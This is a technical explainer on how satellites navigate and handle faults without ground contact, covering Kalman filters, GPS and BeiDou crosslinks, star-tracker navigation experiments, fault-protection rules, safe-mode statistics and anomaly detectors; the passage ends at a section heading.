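The satellite starts from an estimate of its position and velocity and calculates what they will be a short time later, using a force model, a set of equations for everything that pushes or pulls on it. The largest force is the Earth's gravity, including the pull of the bulge at the equator. Smaller forces come from the gravity of the Sun and Moon, the pressure of sunlight and, in low orbit, air drag. *Starling Formation-Flying Optical Experiment* (Kruger, D'Amico and Hwang, 2024) describes software that makes this calculation in 30-second steps on Starling, a group of four NASA satellites, each about the size of a large shoebox.

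A satellite that relies on prediction alone soon has an inaccurate estimate of its position. If the estimate of forward speed is off by $\Delta v$, the real orbit takes slightly more or less time than predicted, and after a time $t$ the position error along the orbit is about $3\,\Delta v\,t$. A speed error of 1 mm per second leads to a position error of 260 metres after a day and 47 km after 180 days, even with a perfect force model.

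The satellite therefore has to measure something that depends on its position, such as its distance from a GPS satellite or the direction of another object. A Kalman filter is the standard way to combine the measurement with the prediction. It stores the estimate $\hat{x}$, which holds the position, the velocity and often the clock error, and a matrix $P$ that describes how uncertain each of those numbers is. The first step is to predict:

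$$\hat{x}_k^- = f(\hat{x}_{k-1}), \qquad P_k^- = F P_{k-1} F^T + Q$$

Here $f$ is the force model, $F$ describes how small errors in the old estimate carry over to the new one, and $Q$ adds the uncertainty of the force model. The minus sign marks values from before the measurement. The satellite then takes a measurement $z_k$, compares it with the value $h(\hat{x}_k^-)$ that the prediction implies, and updates:

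$$K = P_k^- H^T (H P_k^- H^T + R)^{-1}$$

$$\hat{x}_k = \hat{x}_k^- + K\,\big(z_k - h(\hat{x}_k^-)\big), \qquad P_k = (I - KH)\,P_k^-$$

$R$ is the uncertainty of the measurement, $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ describes how much the measurement would change with each part of the estimate. The gain $K$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. For a single coordinate with a predicted position uncertain by 30 metres and a measurement uncertain by 10 metres, the gain is 900/(900 + 100), or 0.9. If the measurement is 20 metres ahead of the prediction, the estimate moves forward by 18 metres, and its uncertainty falls to about 9.5 metres, slightly better than the measurement alone.

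A filter can fail without any hardware fault. If $P$ becomes too small, the gain approaches zero and the filter ignores good measurements while its estimate drifts. Ground analysts would notice this, but an unattended satellite needs its own checks. Starling's software restarts its filter if the estimate disagrees strongly with a fresh calculation from recent sightings, if too many steps pass without a measurement, if several measurements in a row are far from their predicted values, or if the estimate leaves a permitted range.

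### Navigating by GPS in orbit

A receiver needs signals from four GPS satellites to calculate its position immediately, because it has to solve for three coordinates and the error of its own clock. A Kalman filter can work with fewer because it also uses a force model to predict the satellite's motion. Finding position with GPS is easy in low orbit, where reception is about as good as on the ground. TIMED, a NASA research satellite launched in 2001, used its receiver to predict its own ground contacts up to 60 hours ahead.

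A geostationary satellite flies about 15,600 km above the GPS satellites, whose main beams point down at the Earth. It can pick up only the edges of the main beams from GPS satellites on the far side of the planet, and the faint "side lobes" that their antennas emit at wider angles. *Spacecraft Navigator*, by Bamford, Winternitz and Hay, describes tests of a NASA receiver that can detect signals about ten times weaker than a normal space receiver can. In a two-day simulation of a geostationary orbit, the receiver tracked three or four satellites on average and sometimes none, yet its typical position error was under 10 metres once its navigation filter had settled. That would be ample for station-keeping in a slot almost 150 km wide. However, the simulation assumed that a NASA ground service was supplying corrections for errors in the GPS satellites' orbits and clocks.

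The same filter can also be installed on a satellite after launch. In 2025 NASA uploaded it to Starling, which had been in orbit for two years, and ran it on GPS measurements.

### How clock errors grow

GPS measures distance by timing. Each satellite broadcasts the time at which its signal left, and the receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light, so an error of one nanosecond in the satellite's clock changes the distance by 30 cm. A clock whose frequency is wrong by a constant fraction $y$ builds up a time error of

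$$\Delta t = y\,t$$

For $y = 10^{-13}$ and a day of 86,400 seconds, this is 8.6 nanoseconds, or 2.6 metres of range. After 180 days it is 1.6 microseconds, or 466 metres. Atomic clocks also change frequency as they age, which adds a term that grows with the square of time:

$$\Delta t = y\,t + \tfrac{1}{2} D\,t^2$$

If the frequency shifted by a further $10^{-14}$ each day, the second term would come to 14 microseconds after 180 days, or 4.2 km.

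The ground can correct for most of this error without adjusting the clock. It measures the clock's frequency error and ageing rate and uploads a formula that the satellite broadcasts, so that receivers can subtract the predicted error. The unpredictable error remains, and it grows with the age of the upload. Stein, Finn and colleagues (2025) note in *An Analysis of Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance for 2024*, the latest official report on the service, that clock predictions get worse faster than the rest of the message.

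Spare clocks only partly help. According to *GPS III Vespucci*, the newest type of GPS satellite carries three rubidium clocks. If one fails during an outage, the satellite can switch to another, but the new clock has its own frequency error, which no ground station is available to measure.

Other satellites can tolerate much less accurate clocks. An imaging satellite in low orbit moves about 7.6 metres in a millisecond, so time to the nearest millisecond is good enough for most photographs. A simple quartz oscillator that is off by one part in $10^8$ drifts by almost a millisecond a day. After 180 days without correction, the error would reach 0.16 seconds, and the satellite would be more than a kilometre from where its software expected it to be.

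### The plan to run GPS for 180 days alone

The Air Force built an autonomous navigation mode into its Block IIR GPS satellites, which it began launching in 1997. *Ephemeris observability issues in the Global Positioning System (GPS) autonomous navigation (AUTONAV)* (Menn and Bernstein, 1994) describes how the satellites would measure their distances from one another and correct their own broadcasts, with the aim of keeping the service going for 180 days without ground contact. With stored predictions alone, the same satellites had to stay accurate for only 14 days.

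Each pair of satellites exchanges ranging signals in both directions. Let $d$ be the true distance between satellites A and B, and $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ their clock errors. Each one calculates a distance from the signal it receives, and the clocks distort the two results in opposite ways:

$$\rho_{AB} = d + c\,(\delta_B - \delta_A), \qquad \rho_{BA} = d + c\,(\delta_A - \delta_B)$$

Half the sum of the two measured distances is the true distance, because the clock errors cancel. Half their difference, divided by the speed of light $c$, is the error of one clock relative to the other. Real software also corrects for the satellites' movement between the two transmissions. One exchange therefore provides measurements for both the orbit and the clock.

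The National Academies' *Performance Improvements to the Existing GPS Configuration* describes how the Air Force, as of early 1995, planned to have GPS satellites correct their own orbit and clock data. Every 15 minutes, each satellite would measure its distance to all the others in view by UHF radio and swap orbit and clock data with them. An onboard Kalman filter would use the results to calculate corrections, and the satellite would update its broadcast every hour. Crews would first download the ranging data once a day and compare it with the ground's own calculations, and would switch to self-updating only after those tests succeeded. The builder, Martin Marietta, expected about two-thirds of combined orbit and clock errors to be smaller than 1.9 metres after 24 hours.

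Even in this mode, the Air Force planned to upload each satellite's offset from UTC, the world's standard time, every day. The links compare the satellites' clocks only with each other, so if all of them ran fast together, no measurement between them would change. A ship's position fix would hardly be affected, because its receiver solves for a shared clock error anyway, but a telecoms network that takes its time from GPS would gradually drift from UTC.

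The study's committee was at least as interested in what the links could do while ground control was still working. It estimated that the error should be no more than 1.2 metres if the control station combined the ranging data with its own and sent out new corrections every hour. The committee also suggested, as the National Academies noted, that a satellite out of contact with the ground could report a fault through a neighbour and receive commands the same way.

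The 1.9 metres was a forecast made before the first launch, and published measurements of the self-updating mode's performance in orbit are hard to find. The mode did not replace the daily upload. *Block IIR Lifetimes and GPS Sustainment* (Marquis and Riggs, 2010) reported that regular operations for these satellites still began with "normal daily navigation data uploads", as for every other GPS satellite. Crews also loaded backup ephemeris data every ten months. In 2024 the data broadcast by the remaining Block IIR and closely related Block IIR-M satellites was on average 10.8 hours old, about what one upload a day, or slightly more, would produce. Public accounts do not make clear whether the Air Force ever let the satellites run the live service by themselves, even briefly.

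### What the satellites cannot measure from each other

Distances between satellites leave another gap, and better equipment would not close it. Suppose that the estimated positions $r_i$ of all the satellites are wrong by the same rotation $M$ about the centre of the Earth. Then

$$\lVert M r_i - M r_j \rVert = \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert$$

for every pair, so all the predicted distances still match the measured ones. A filter that uses only those distances has nothing to correct.

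The force model helps a filter detect some rotations of the constellation. The Earth's bulge makes an orbit's plane swing slowly around the polar axis at a rate that depends on the orbit's tilt, so a tilt of the whole constellation shows up over time. But the Earth's gravity is almost the same all the way round the equator, so the forces barely change if the whole constellation turns about the polar axis. The satellites would not detect a turn of one millionth of a radian, which would shift the computed position of a user at the equator 6.4 metres east or west.

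The Earth's rotation causes the same difficulty. Receivers need satellite positions in coordinates that turn with the ground, but the Earth's speed of rotation varies slightly because winds and ocean currents exchange momentum with it. A satellite cut off from ground control has to rely on an old forecast of this rotation. If the forecast is wrong by 10 milliseconds after six months, positions calculated at the equator are off by about 4.7 metres. The error is in the same direction for all users, so aircraft flying in formation could still rely on their positions relative to one another, but a bomb aimed at map coordinates would land to one side of its target.

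The satellites need an outside reference for the constellation's orientation. In the Block IIR design, the ground uploads a long-term prediction of each orbit, which fixes the orientation at the start of the outage but gets less reliable as the months pass. A single surviving ground transmitter at a known location would do better, because the satellites could measure their distance to it as they do to one another. Cameras that photograph satellites against the stars could reveal a rotation of the constellation, but not an error in the predicted rotation of the Earth, since the stars don't turn with the ground.

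GPS satellites with working crosslinks could plausibly navigate for six months with errors of metres if someone had loaded good predictions beforehand. A system with even one surviving ground transmitter would do much better than one with none.

### What happens when GPS uploads are late

The 2024 performance report includes a small sample of GPS operating with less ground support than usual. A satellite normally broadcasts a series of short-term predictions, each valid for about four hours, and replaces them every two hours. If the next upload is late, the satellite broadcasts stored predictions that cover longer periods.

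Stein and colleagues counted 66 cases in 2024 in which a satellite in normal use did this. They occurred on 16 days and affected 24 of the 31 satellites, but none of the six GPS III satellites. The shortest lasted 8 minutes and the longest 20 hours and 24.5 minutes. The report gives the average as 4 hours 24 minutes, but the durations it lists for individual satellites imply an average of about eight hours. Operators attributed similar episodes in earlier years to tests of the backup control station, antenna maintenance and more urgent work on other satellites.

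Users would have noticed little. The report includes these periods in its accuracy statistics, and GPS still met every accuracy standard for its basic civilian signal. On the best satellites, the error hardly grew in the first day after an upload. Less stable satellites tended to get more than one upload a day, which hides how fast their errors would have grown with fewer uploads.

The US government's standard requires range errors to stay within 388 metres 95 percent of the time after 14 days without an upload. No satellite in normal use went that long in 2024, so the report could not test this limit. A constant clock frequency error of about one part in $10^{12}$ would produce roughly that much range error in 14 days, and a clock ten times better would produce less than a tenth of it. The limit is therefore probably cautious. But if a war silenced the control stations, the data from all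 31 satellites would become outdated together, whereas in 2024 a receiver could normally use other satellites with fresh uploads.

### BeiDou's crosslinks

China has made far more use of crosslinks between satellites in its navigation system, BeiDou. China has had difficulty placing ground stations around the world, according to *Cooperative Design of Ranging and Communication for In-Band Full-Duplex Inter-Satellite Links* (2026), so it cannot easily track its satellites when they are on the other side of the planet. The crosslinks make up for the missing stations every day, not only in emergencies.

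China launched five test satellites with inter-satellite links in 2015 and 2016, and they determined their orbits to better than 2 metres, according to *A New Measurement Method for BDS Inter-Satellite Link* (2025). The third-generation system, BeiDou-3, opened worldwide in July 2020. The same paper describes a calculation by Guo and colleagues, who used 30 days of measurements from 18 satellites and kept each satellite's three-dimensional position error below 2.3 metres. The links evidently measure well enough to keep track of position, although a rotation of the constellation has much less time to build up in 30 days than in 180.

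One satellite could collect everyone's measurements and run a single filter for the whole constellation. With 30 satellites and six numbers for each orbit, the estimate would contain 180 numbers and the matrix $P$ would have 32,400 entries. The arithmetic needed to update a filter grows roughly with the cube of its size, so this one would need about 27,000 times as much as a filter for one satellite. The satellite running it would also be an especially valuable target for an enemy, and a random fault there could stop the filter for the whole constellation.

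*Distributed Orbit Determination for Global Navigation Satellite System with Inter-Satellite Link* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) argues for having each satellite estimate its own orbit. Each satellite then has to use its neighbours' reported positions as reference points, and those positions also contain errors. If satellites A and B use each other's positions to correct their own, the uncertainty they calculate can end up far too low. One of the filters the paper studies deals with this by increasing the uncertainty $R$ of each measurement to allow for the neighbour's error.

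Other Chinese teams have looked at both approaches. *Lightweight Onboard Routing and Topology Co-Construction for Autonomous GNSSs* (2026) cites Cheng and colleagues, who checked that a single shared filter could run within a satellite's processor and memory limits, and Xia and colleagues, who tried to reduce the need for uploaded reference orbits. According to the paper, researchers have studied autonomous operation over 90 days for BeiDou, half the period for GPS. The paper itself focuses on the links between satellites. Without the ground, the satellites have to work out on board which pairs connect and when, and what route each message takes.

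### Navigating by sight

If GPS fails, a satellite can still use a camera to help find its position. Almost every satellite carries a star tracker, a small camera used to work out which way the satellite is pointing by recognising stars. The same camera can see other satellites as moving dots. Their positions against the stars give precise directions to them, and an enemy cannot jam the starlight.

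An image shows the direction to another satellite but not its distance, so a dot could be a satellite 50 km away or one 100 km away moving in a larger pattern. The force model gradually resolves this ambiguity, because the time an orbit takes depends on its size. Kruger and colleagues tested the method on Starling in the StarFOX experiment from November 2023 to May 2024. Three of the four satellites took part, because the fourth had communication and propulsion trouble. Each photographed the others every minute or two with the star tracker it already had.

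In the first tests, satellites measured the positions of their neighbours. After one satellite had tracked two others for 21 hours, its estimate of the distance to the nearer one, about 50 km away, was uncertain by 1.3 percent, or roughly 650 metres. When three satellites shared their sightings by radio, the uncertainty fell to 0.6 percent for targets about 80 and 130 km away. Some of that improvement was accidental, because a satellite whose filter restarted sent out its GPS position as a stand-in, and the receiving satellite used it as a measurement. The uncertainty stayed close to 0.6 percent late in the test, which suggests that the sightings alone could keep it there.

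All of those tests relied on GPS for the observing satellite's own orbit. The test that matters most for a military satellite without GPS, finding its own orbit from sightings alone, failed in flight on 9 and 16 May 2024 because of problems with the crosslink. The team later ran the flight software on the ground, using simulated radio links and about 3,300 real images taken over 40 hours. The software reduced an initial position error of 6,950 metres to 1,200 metres, and an initial error half that size to 850 metres.

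An error of that size is well within the limit DSCS III's crew worked to, and would be small enough for aiming most antennas. It would degrade precise imaging and make a navigation broadcast useless.

StarFOX also exposed faults that simulations had not revealed. The satellites were much dimmer than expected, and those more than 100 km away were often indistinguishable from noise. In one test, the image time stamps were off by 0.4 seconds, long enough for a satellite in that orbit to travel 3 km, and the error biased the results until the team corrected for it. The software also ran out of memory and crashed during its first experiments. Before launch, engineers had been unable to feed it images while it was installed on the satellite. In each case, people on the ground found the cause and changed the software or its settings, which they could not do during an outage.

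A second Starling experiment, FALCON, which NASA announced in August 2026, did not need cooperating neighbours. The satellite carried the US military's public catalogue of about 20,000 objects and their predicted orbits. Software matched the dots in the satellite's pictures to catalogue entries, then used those objects as landmarks to work out the satellite's orbit. This was the first time a satellite had done so. NASA has not published how accurate the resulting positions were, so it is not yet clear whether FALCON improved on StarFOX's 850 to 1,200 metres.

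The catalogue would be a weakness in a long outage because it comes from tracking stations on the ground, and drag makes predictions for objects in low orbit unreliable within days or weeks. FALCON's other result suggests that a satellite may be able to update the catalogue itself. Over three days, the satellite improved the known orbits of more than 200 objects without help from operators, and its predictions were better than those from the ground. However, NASA ran this as a separate experiment from finding the satellite's own position. To navigate for six months, a satellite would have to do both at once, using its position to correct the orbits of its landmarks while using those landmarks to correct its position. Errors in one could then pass to the other, as they can between BeiDou satellites.

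NASA plans to let all four Starling satellites share their sightings later this year. Howell (2026), in *NASA satellites ace world's 1st 'lost-in-space' GPS-free navigation experiment*, reported that the mission will run until at least 2028 and that the Space Force has also begun looking for alternatives to GPS because the small number of GPS satellites could be vulnerable to attack.

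## Finding and repairing faults on board

During a long outage, a satellite must rely on its own fault protection, the on-board functions that detect a failure, isolate it and switch to something that works. Nearly every satellite has some fault protection, but its aim is usually modest. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a design guide that draws on Voyager, Galileo and two other planetary missions, calls for a safe state that a spacecraft can hold for about two weeks while people work out what went wrong.

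### From a bad reading to a working spare

Suppose the bearing of a reaction wheel begins to seize. Sensors measure the wheel's speed, motor current and temperature, and software called a monitor compares each value with a limit. A single high reading may be electrical noise, so the monitor counts consecutive readings that break the limit and responds only when the count reaches a set number. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, calls this counter a persistence filter. The delay can also give equipment time to start up or let another monitor respond first.

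The satellite then isolates the wheel by cutting its power, turns on the spare and checks that it responds. Finally, it records which monitor tripped, when, on what value, and what the satellite did next. This is the audit trail Marshall required in 1981.

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several bad readings in a row before it acts. If a sensor gives a false high reading once in 1,000 samples and the monitor checks it every second, acting on single readings would cause about 86 false alarms a day. Requiring three consecutive bad readings would delay the response by two seconds but cut the chance of a false alarm to 1.6 percent over 180 days, as long as the errors are independent. This method cannot detect that a sensor has stuck at a high value, so JPL asks for a second, independent measurement before any severe response, such as a hardware swap that the satellite cannot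 reverse.

Designers normally assume that only one fault happens at a time. Morgan explains that while the software is responding to a fault, it treats anything else it detects as a symptom of that fault. This keeps the software's behaviour predictable, but the assumption is less reliable during a long outage, because the satellite may already have used the spare that a response depends on.

### A rule for a falling battery

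The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) writes much of its fault protection as "if-then" rules. *APL Spacecraft Autonomy* (Cancro, 2010) describes the format APL used on ACE, a solar research spacecraft launched in 1997. The computer scanned the rules at a regular interval. Each rule tested whether one measurement was equal to, not equal to, greater than or less than a fixed number, or whether it was inside or outside a fixed range. If the result was true enough times, the computer issued a command or ran a stored block of commands.

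A rule in this format for a satellite with a 28-volt power supply might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Battery voltage |
| Test | Less than A |
| Value of A | 25 volts |
| True results needed | 10 |
| Command | Run a stored block: payload off, wait 5 seconds, heaters off |

The satellite scans its voltage once a second and turns off its payload if the voltage stays low for about ten seconds, as it would after a solar panel fails. A two-second dip when a motor starts is too short to trigger this.

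A satellite may have one rule that turns its heaters off to save power and a second that turns the battery heater on whenever the battery falls below 0°C. When the satellite passes through the Earth's shadow, the first rule turns the heaters off and the battery cools, which lowers its voltage further. The second rule then turns the battery heater back on, which drains the battery. Each rule makes sense by itself, but together they can switch the heater on and off until the battery is empty.

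On later spacecraft, APL gave responses different priorities and let rules turn other rules on or off. The number of rules rose from 64 on ACE to 259 on CONTOUR, a 2002 comet probe, which increased the number of pairs that could interact from 2,016 to 33,411. Later missions had fewer but more complicated rules. Cancro concluded that adding features to simple rules had produced systems that were hard to understand and slow to test. On one mission, testers spent six staff-months checking 66 requirements.

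An automatic fault response helped destroy Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA orbiter, in November 2006. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traces the loss to a correction that operators had written to the wrong memory address five months earlier. The mistake removed the limits on a solar panel's movement and corrupted the direction for pointing the main antenna in an emergency. When a routine command drove the panel against its stop, the fault protection treated the panel as stuck and turned the spacecraft to an emergency attitude that put one battery in direct sunlight.

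One of the spacecraft's two batteries overheated. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery. The other battery could not support the spacecraft alone, and both ran down, probably within 12 hours. Nobody on the ground knew because the antenna was pointing away from Earth. According to NASA, the programmed safety response did not check whether the spacecraft's new orientation was thermally safe.

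### Safe mode when nobody will call

JPL's guide says a spacecraft in safe mode should turn off all non-essential equipment, and its software should not restart an ordinary command sequence it has stopped. Ground controllers diagnose the fault and return the spacecraft to normal operation.

Juno, a NASA probe at Jupiter, entered safe mode twice on 4 April 2025, once before and once after a close pass of the planet. Each time it restarted its computer, turned off non-essential functions and pointed its antenna at Earth, as designed, according to NASA. Its science instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby. *Space AI* (2025) describes the same cautious approach as typical of recovery in orbit, with the spacecraft isolating the suspect part, entering a known safe mode and waiting for people to check.

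Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, analysed a database of 240 safe-mode events on 21 spacecraft. They fitted a curve for the probability that the next event happens within $t$ days of the last one, or of the start of the mission:

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/228)^{0.867}}$$

This gives 27 percent for 60 days, 56 percent for 180 days and 80 percent for 400 days. In a similar curve for recovery, ground teams restore about 72 percent of spacecraft within 72 hours, and the median recovery time is around 43 hours.

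If a satellite followed the first curve and had no way to leave safe mode by itself, it would lose all the time between the event and the end of the outage. The average loss over 180 days is

$$\int_0^{180} F(t)\,dt \approx 60\ \text{days}$$

or a third of the outage. This is only a rough guide for military satellites, because the data come from interplanetary missions. Some of those events also had operational causes, and an isolated satellite receives no new commands that could contain mistakes. But even a much lower rate would make safe mode one of the largest threats to a six-month mission.

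### Time to criticality

Designers need a way to decide which faults a satellite must handle by itself. Badger, Higbee and colleagues (2018), in *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*, studied a NASA ship that would wait in orbit around Mars while its crew was on the surface. They defined time to criticality as the time from the first sign of a problem until the problem critically affects operations, if no human responds.

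A fault needs an on-board response if this time is shorter than the time people would take to help:

$$t_{\text{critical}} < t_{\text{contact}} + t_{\text{diagnosis}} + t_{\text{command}}$$

The terms on the right are the wait for the next contact, the time to find the cause and the time to send a remedy. JPL's guide uses a simple version of this test, which calls for an on-board response only if the spacecraft must act within two weeks or a response from the ground is impractical. In a six-month outage, the wait for contact may be 180 days, so nearly every fault that can do lasting harm needs an on-board response.

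Some faults develop too quickly for a ground crew to respond. In Morgan's example, a valve on Cassini, NASA's Saturn orbiter, fails to close after pressurising the fuel tanks. The pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first warning reached Earth, more than an hour later. Other faults develop more slowly. Mars Global Surveyor's batteries lasted about half a day, and Galaxy 15's wheels took more than eight months to reach the point where the satellite lost its lock on the Earth.

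Good design can give a satellite more time to recover from a fault. Suppose a satellite loses its solar power with 800 watt-hours left in its battery. At a normal load of 400 watts it has two hours, but if it cuts the load to 100 watts it has eight. That is still too short if the satellite is in low orbit and uses one ground station, because contacts can be ten hours apart. If it can turn a damaged panel towards the Sun and collect 100 watts, it can meet the reduced load and survive indefinitely.

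For faults in computers and data equipment that need an immediate response, Badger and colleagues judged that the time to criticality was seconds and should be months. For communications, they wanted to extend it from minutes or hours to days. These were expert judgements about a crewed ship, but they show how much current designs depend on quick human help. The study recommended more on-board autonomy, and simpler connections between systems so that a fault in one is less likely to disturb the others.

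### Continuing with a damaged satellite

After a fault, a satellite can carry on with whatever still works. A relay with a failed amplifier could keep serving some of its users, and an imaging satellite with a weak battery could take pictures only in sunlight. Cancro argued that future fault protection should aim to rebuild a working system rather than just a safe one.

Planetary probes already handle faults without ground control for short periods. During a critical event, such as firing the engine to enter orbit around a planet, JPL's rules put finishing the event ahead of the spacecraft's safety. A military satellite in a war is arguably in a critical event that lasts for months. But its designers could not rehearse six months of unknown faults in the detail with which a probe's designers can rehearse an engine burn.

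| Response | Spares | Sensors | Computing | Main danger in a long outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go into safe mode | Enough to survive | Enough to show that something is wrong | A fixed list of commands | The mission stops until the crew returns |
| Switch to a spare and continue | One for each critical unit | Enough to show which unit failed | A tested response for each listed fault | A wrong diagnosis wastes a good unit |
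| Continue in reduced form | Fewer, if the mission can shrink | Enough to show what still works | Software that recalculates power and pointing limits and drops tasks | Continued use makes the damage worse |

How much a spare reduces risk depends on how reliably the satellite's software detects a failure and switches to the spare. Suppose a satellite needs three working reaction wheels for full control, and each has a 2 percent chance of failing in six months. With only three wheels, it has a 5.9 percent chance of losing full control. A fourth wheel cuts this to 0.23 percent if the software always detects the failure and switches correctly. If the software does so only nine times in ten, the risk is about 1 percent, roughly four times as high.

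### Rules, models and learned detectors

Many spacecraft monitoring systems still rely on fixed limits, according to *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026). The main alternatives are software that reasons from a model of the satellite and software that learns normal behaviour from past data.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | What causes false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
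| Fixed rules | Listed faults that push a value past a limit | Slow wear, and odd combinations of normal values | Failed sensors, and unusual but healthy conditions |
| Model-based diagnosis | Any behaviour that contradicts the model, including some unforeseen faults | Faults in parts that the model leaves out | A model that no longer matches an ageing satellite |
| Learned detection | Unusual patterns, even within normal limits | Faults that resemble normal operation | Manoeuvres, ageing and other harmless changes |

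The biggest weakness of fixed rules is that engineers have to think of each fault first. In the late 1980s Kruchten and Todd, of the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, reported that most spacecraft anomalies were unique and unanticipated. They suggested that this was a side effect of good engineering, because engineers make a failure very unlikely once they identify it, so the remaining failures tend to be ones nobody thought of. This makes the 1981 study group's target of anticipating 98 percent of failures look optimistic.

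Kruchten and Todd favoured model-based reasoning, which describes how the satellite should work rather than every way it can fail. The software predicts what each sensor should read, then looks for a failure that would explain any difference. For example, a wheel's speed sensor may read zero while the gyroscopes show the satellite turning as commanded. The software would diagnose a failed sensor, because that explains both readings and a stopped wheel explains only the zero. Software following a fixed rule might have replaced the healthy wheel. NASA's Remote Agent experiment tried this kind of diagnosis in flight in 1999.

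The method needs an accurate model of every important part, including how each one has changed since launch. Kruchten and Todd warned that nobody had shown the method could scale to a whole satellite. After a fault, the software may also have to track several possible explanations until new data rule some out.

*Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels* (2025) tested a narrower model on simulated data with four types of fault. The model detected one type with 100 percent accuracy. In its worst confusion, it mistook another type for that one 14 percent of the time. This would matter little if the satellite could only fix either fault by replacing the whole wheel.

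Learned detectors often use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and tries to reconstruct them. After training on healthy data, it reconstructs normal patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests a fault. In *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on 16 measurements from four reaction wheels on a European satellite. They then added artificial faults to the data, including noise, spikes and sudden steps. For every type of fault, the network gave a faulty sample a higher error than a healthy one at least 97 percent of the time.

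The team set the alarm threshold to allow fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 healthy samples. At a rate of one in 1,000, a detector that judged one sample a minute would raise about 260 false alarms in 180 days. If the satellite had one real fault in that time, well over 99 percent of its alarms would be false. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove the random ones, but not those caused by a long manoeuvre.

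Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to detecting faults on board. Goetze (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, fitted detectors into 0.36 to 6.25 percent of the memory of a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units. On stored European data, his best approach scored 92.7 percent on a measure that penalises false alarms more than missed faults.

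Real faults for testing fault detectors are scarce. *Hera AI FDIR* (Voldrich, Luschykov and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for the reaction wheels of Hera, a European asteroid probe. The first four months of flight data contained no real anomalies, so the team had to invent some for testing. They also found a high risk of false alarms when the wheels responded to legitimate commands. They had run the software on the same type of processor that Hera carries, but had not yet installed it on the probe.

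Learned fault detectors have been used longest in control centres on the ground. Since 2022, Germany's space operations centre has used one to check more than 1,000 measurements from two radar satellites. In *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations*, Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues (2025) reported that it found all the relevant anomalies in most continuous measurements, such as voltages and temperatures, over the period they analysed. Their main concern is now false alarms, especially from on-off settings and counters. They planned to test a version in orbit on a CubeSat due for launch in early 2026, but noted that rapid detection on board had proved difficult in a French experiment.

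EUMETSAT, Europe's weather satellite agency, had similar results with its Sentinel-3 satellites. Its software detected unusual behaviour much faster than engineers did, but also flagged many harmless changes. *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM* (Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when one instrument's cooling stops. Temperatures shift across the satellite, heaters behave differently, and gas escaping from the warming instrument changes the speed of the reaction wheels. The software can flag all these changes at once, obscuring the original cause. The team reduced the problem by specifying in the software which measurements influence others, but judged that such tools were still far from identifying true faults reliably, on the ground or in orbit.

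A false alarm could make an isolated satellite use up a spare, whereas in a control centre it takes some of an engineer's time. For now, learned detectors seem best suited to triggering steps the satellite can easily reverse, such as taking more measurements or reducing the load on a suspect part.

*SatMend* (2026) uses language-model agents to prepare software repairs on the ground and sends them to the satellite during intermittent contacts. This could speed up recovery after an outage, but a satellite with no ground contact would not receive the repairs.

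### When silence triggers a response

A command-loss timer counts down from a set value, usually several days, and resets whenever a command arrives. If it reaches zero, the spacecraft acts as if its own radio has failed. As Morgan describes, Cassini would then enter safe mode, wait 15 hours for a command, and start switching between radio units and antennas, with pauses of five to seven hours between changes. If nothing worked, it would switch to its other main computer and begin again. Most fault responses stop after a set number of attempts, but this one would continue until a command arrived.

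This is a sensible last resort for a planetary probe, but a military satellite with a five-day timer would stop its mission on the fifth day of a war and then change its equipment about 700 times over the next 175 days. An enemy could cause this without damaging the satellite, by keeping it from receiving commands for five days.

A timer of more than six months would avoid this, but a real radio failure would then cut the satellite off for just as long. A better design might respond in stages. After a few days, the satellite could try its spare receiver while the payload kept working, then look for a signal through a neighbouring satellite, and restart the radio only after several weeks. It would lose little during a long absence and still be easy to reach if its ground crew returned.

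### Radiation and attacks

Radiation can permanently destroy electronics, or it can cause a single-event upset, a temporary error such as a flipped bit in memory. *Modeling of Radiation Effects on Spacecraft Hardware* treats the two separately because a satellite can recover from an upset. Error-correcting memory can typically repair one wrong bit in each word but not two. A program called a scrubber therefore reads through the memory regularly and corrects single errors before a second occurs in the same word. Scrubbing twice as often roughly halves the rate of double errors.

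If a flipped bit crashes the computer, a restart usually fixes it. But if the satellite needs permission from the ground to resume its mission, the crash could stop its useful work until ground control returns.

Attacks are harder to handle because they can look like ordinary faults. The effect of a laser aimed at a camera may resemble a failing sensor, and malicious changes to memory may resemble radiation damage. JPL's guide allows fault protection to cover sabotage but does not require it. *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* (2026) reviews the detection of health problems and of intruders separately, but a satellite cut off from the ground has to tell them apart.

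Attackers can also exploit fault protection. SPARTA's *Safe-Mode Activation Due to Signal Jamming*, an entry in the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, warns that jamming may be a deliberate attempt to push a satellite into safe mode, where it may have weaker protections. Some spacecraft also enter safe mode after missed contacts, so safe mode alone does not prove that anyone is jamming. An attacker who could falsify sensor readings might make a satellite discard its healthy parts one by one. An intruder could also plant a bad value like the one that accidentally led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor, and leave it unnoticed for months.

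The pattern of changes can help distinguish radiation upsets from attacks. Radiation flips bits more or less at random, and more often during solar storms, while an attack is likely to change useful settings and may return after a restart. Kruchten and Todd argued that a model-based system would not need a list of hostile acts, because it could detect that the satellite was not behaving as it should. The satellite may not need to be certain of the cause, since restoring software from a protected copy and saving a record of the changes would be reasonable in either case.

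### A small contract for an old problem

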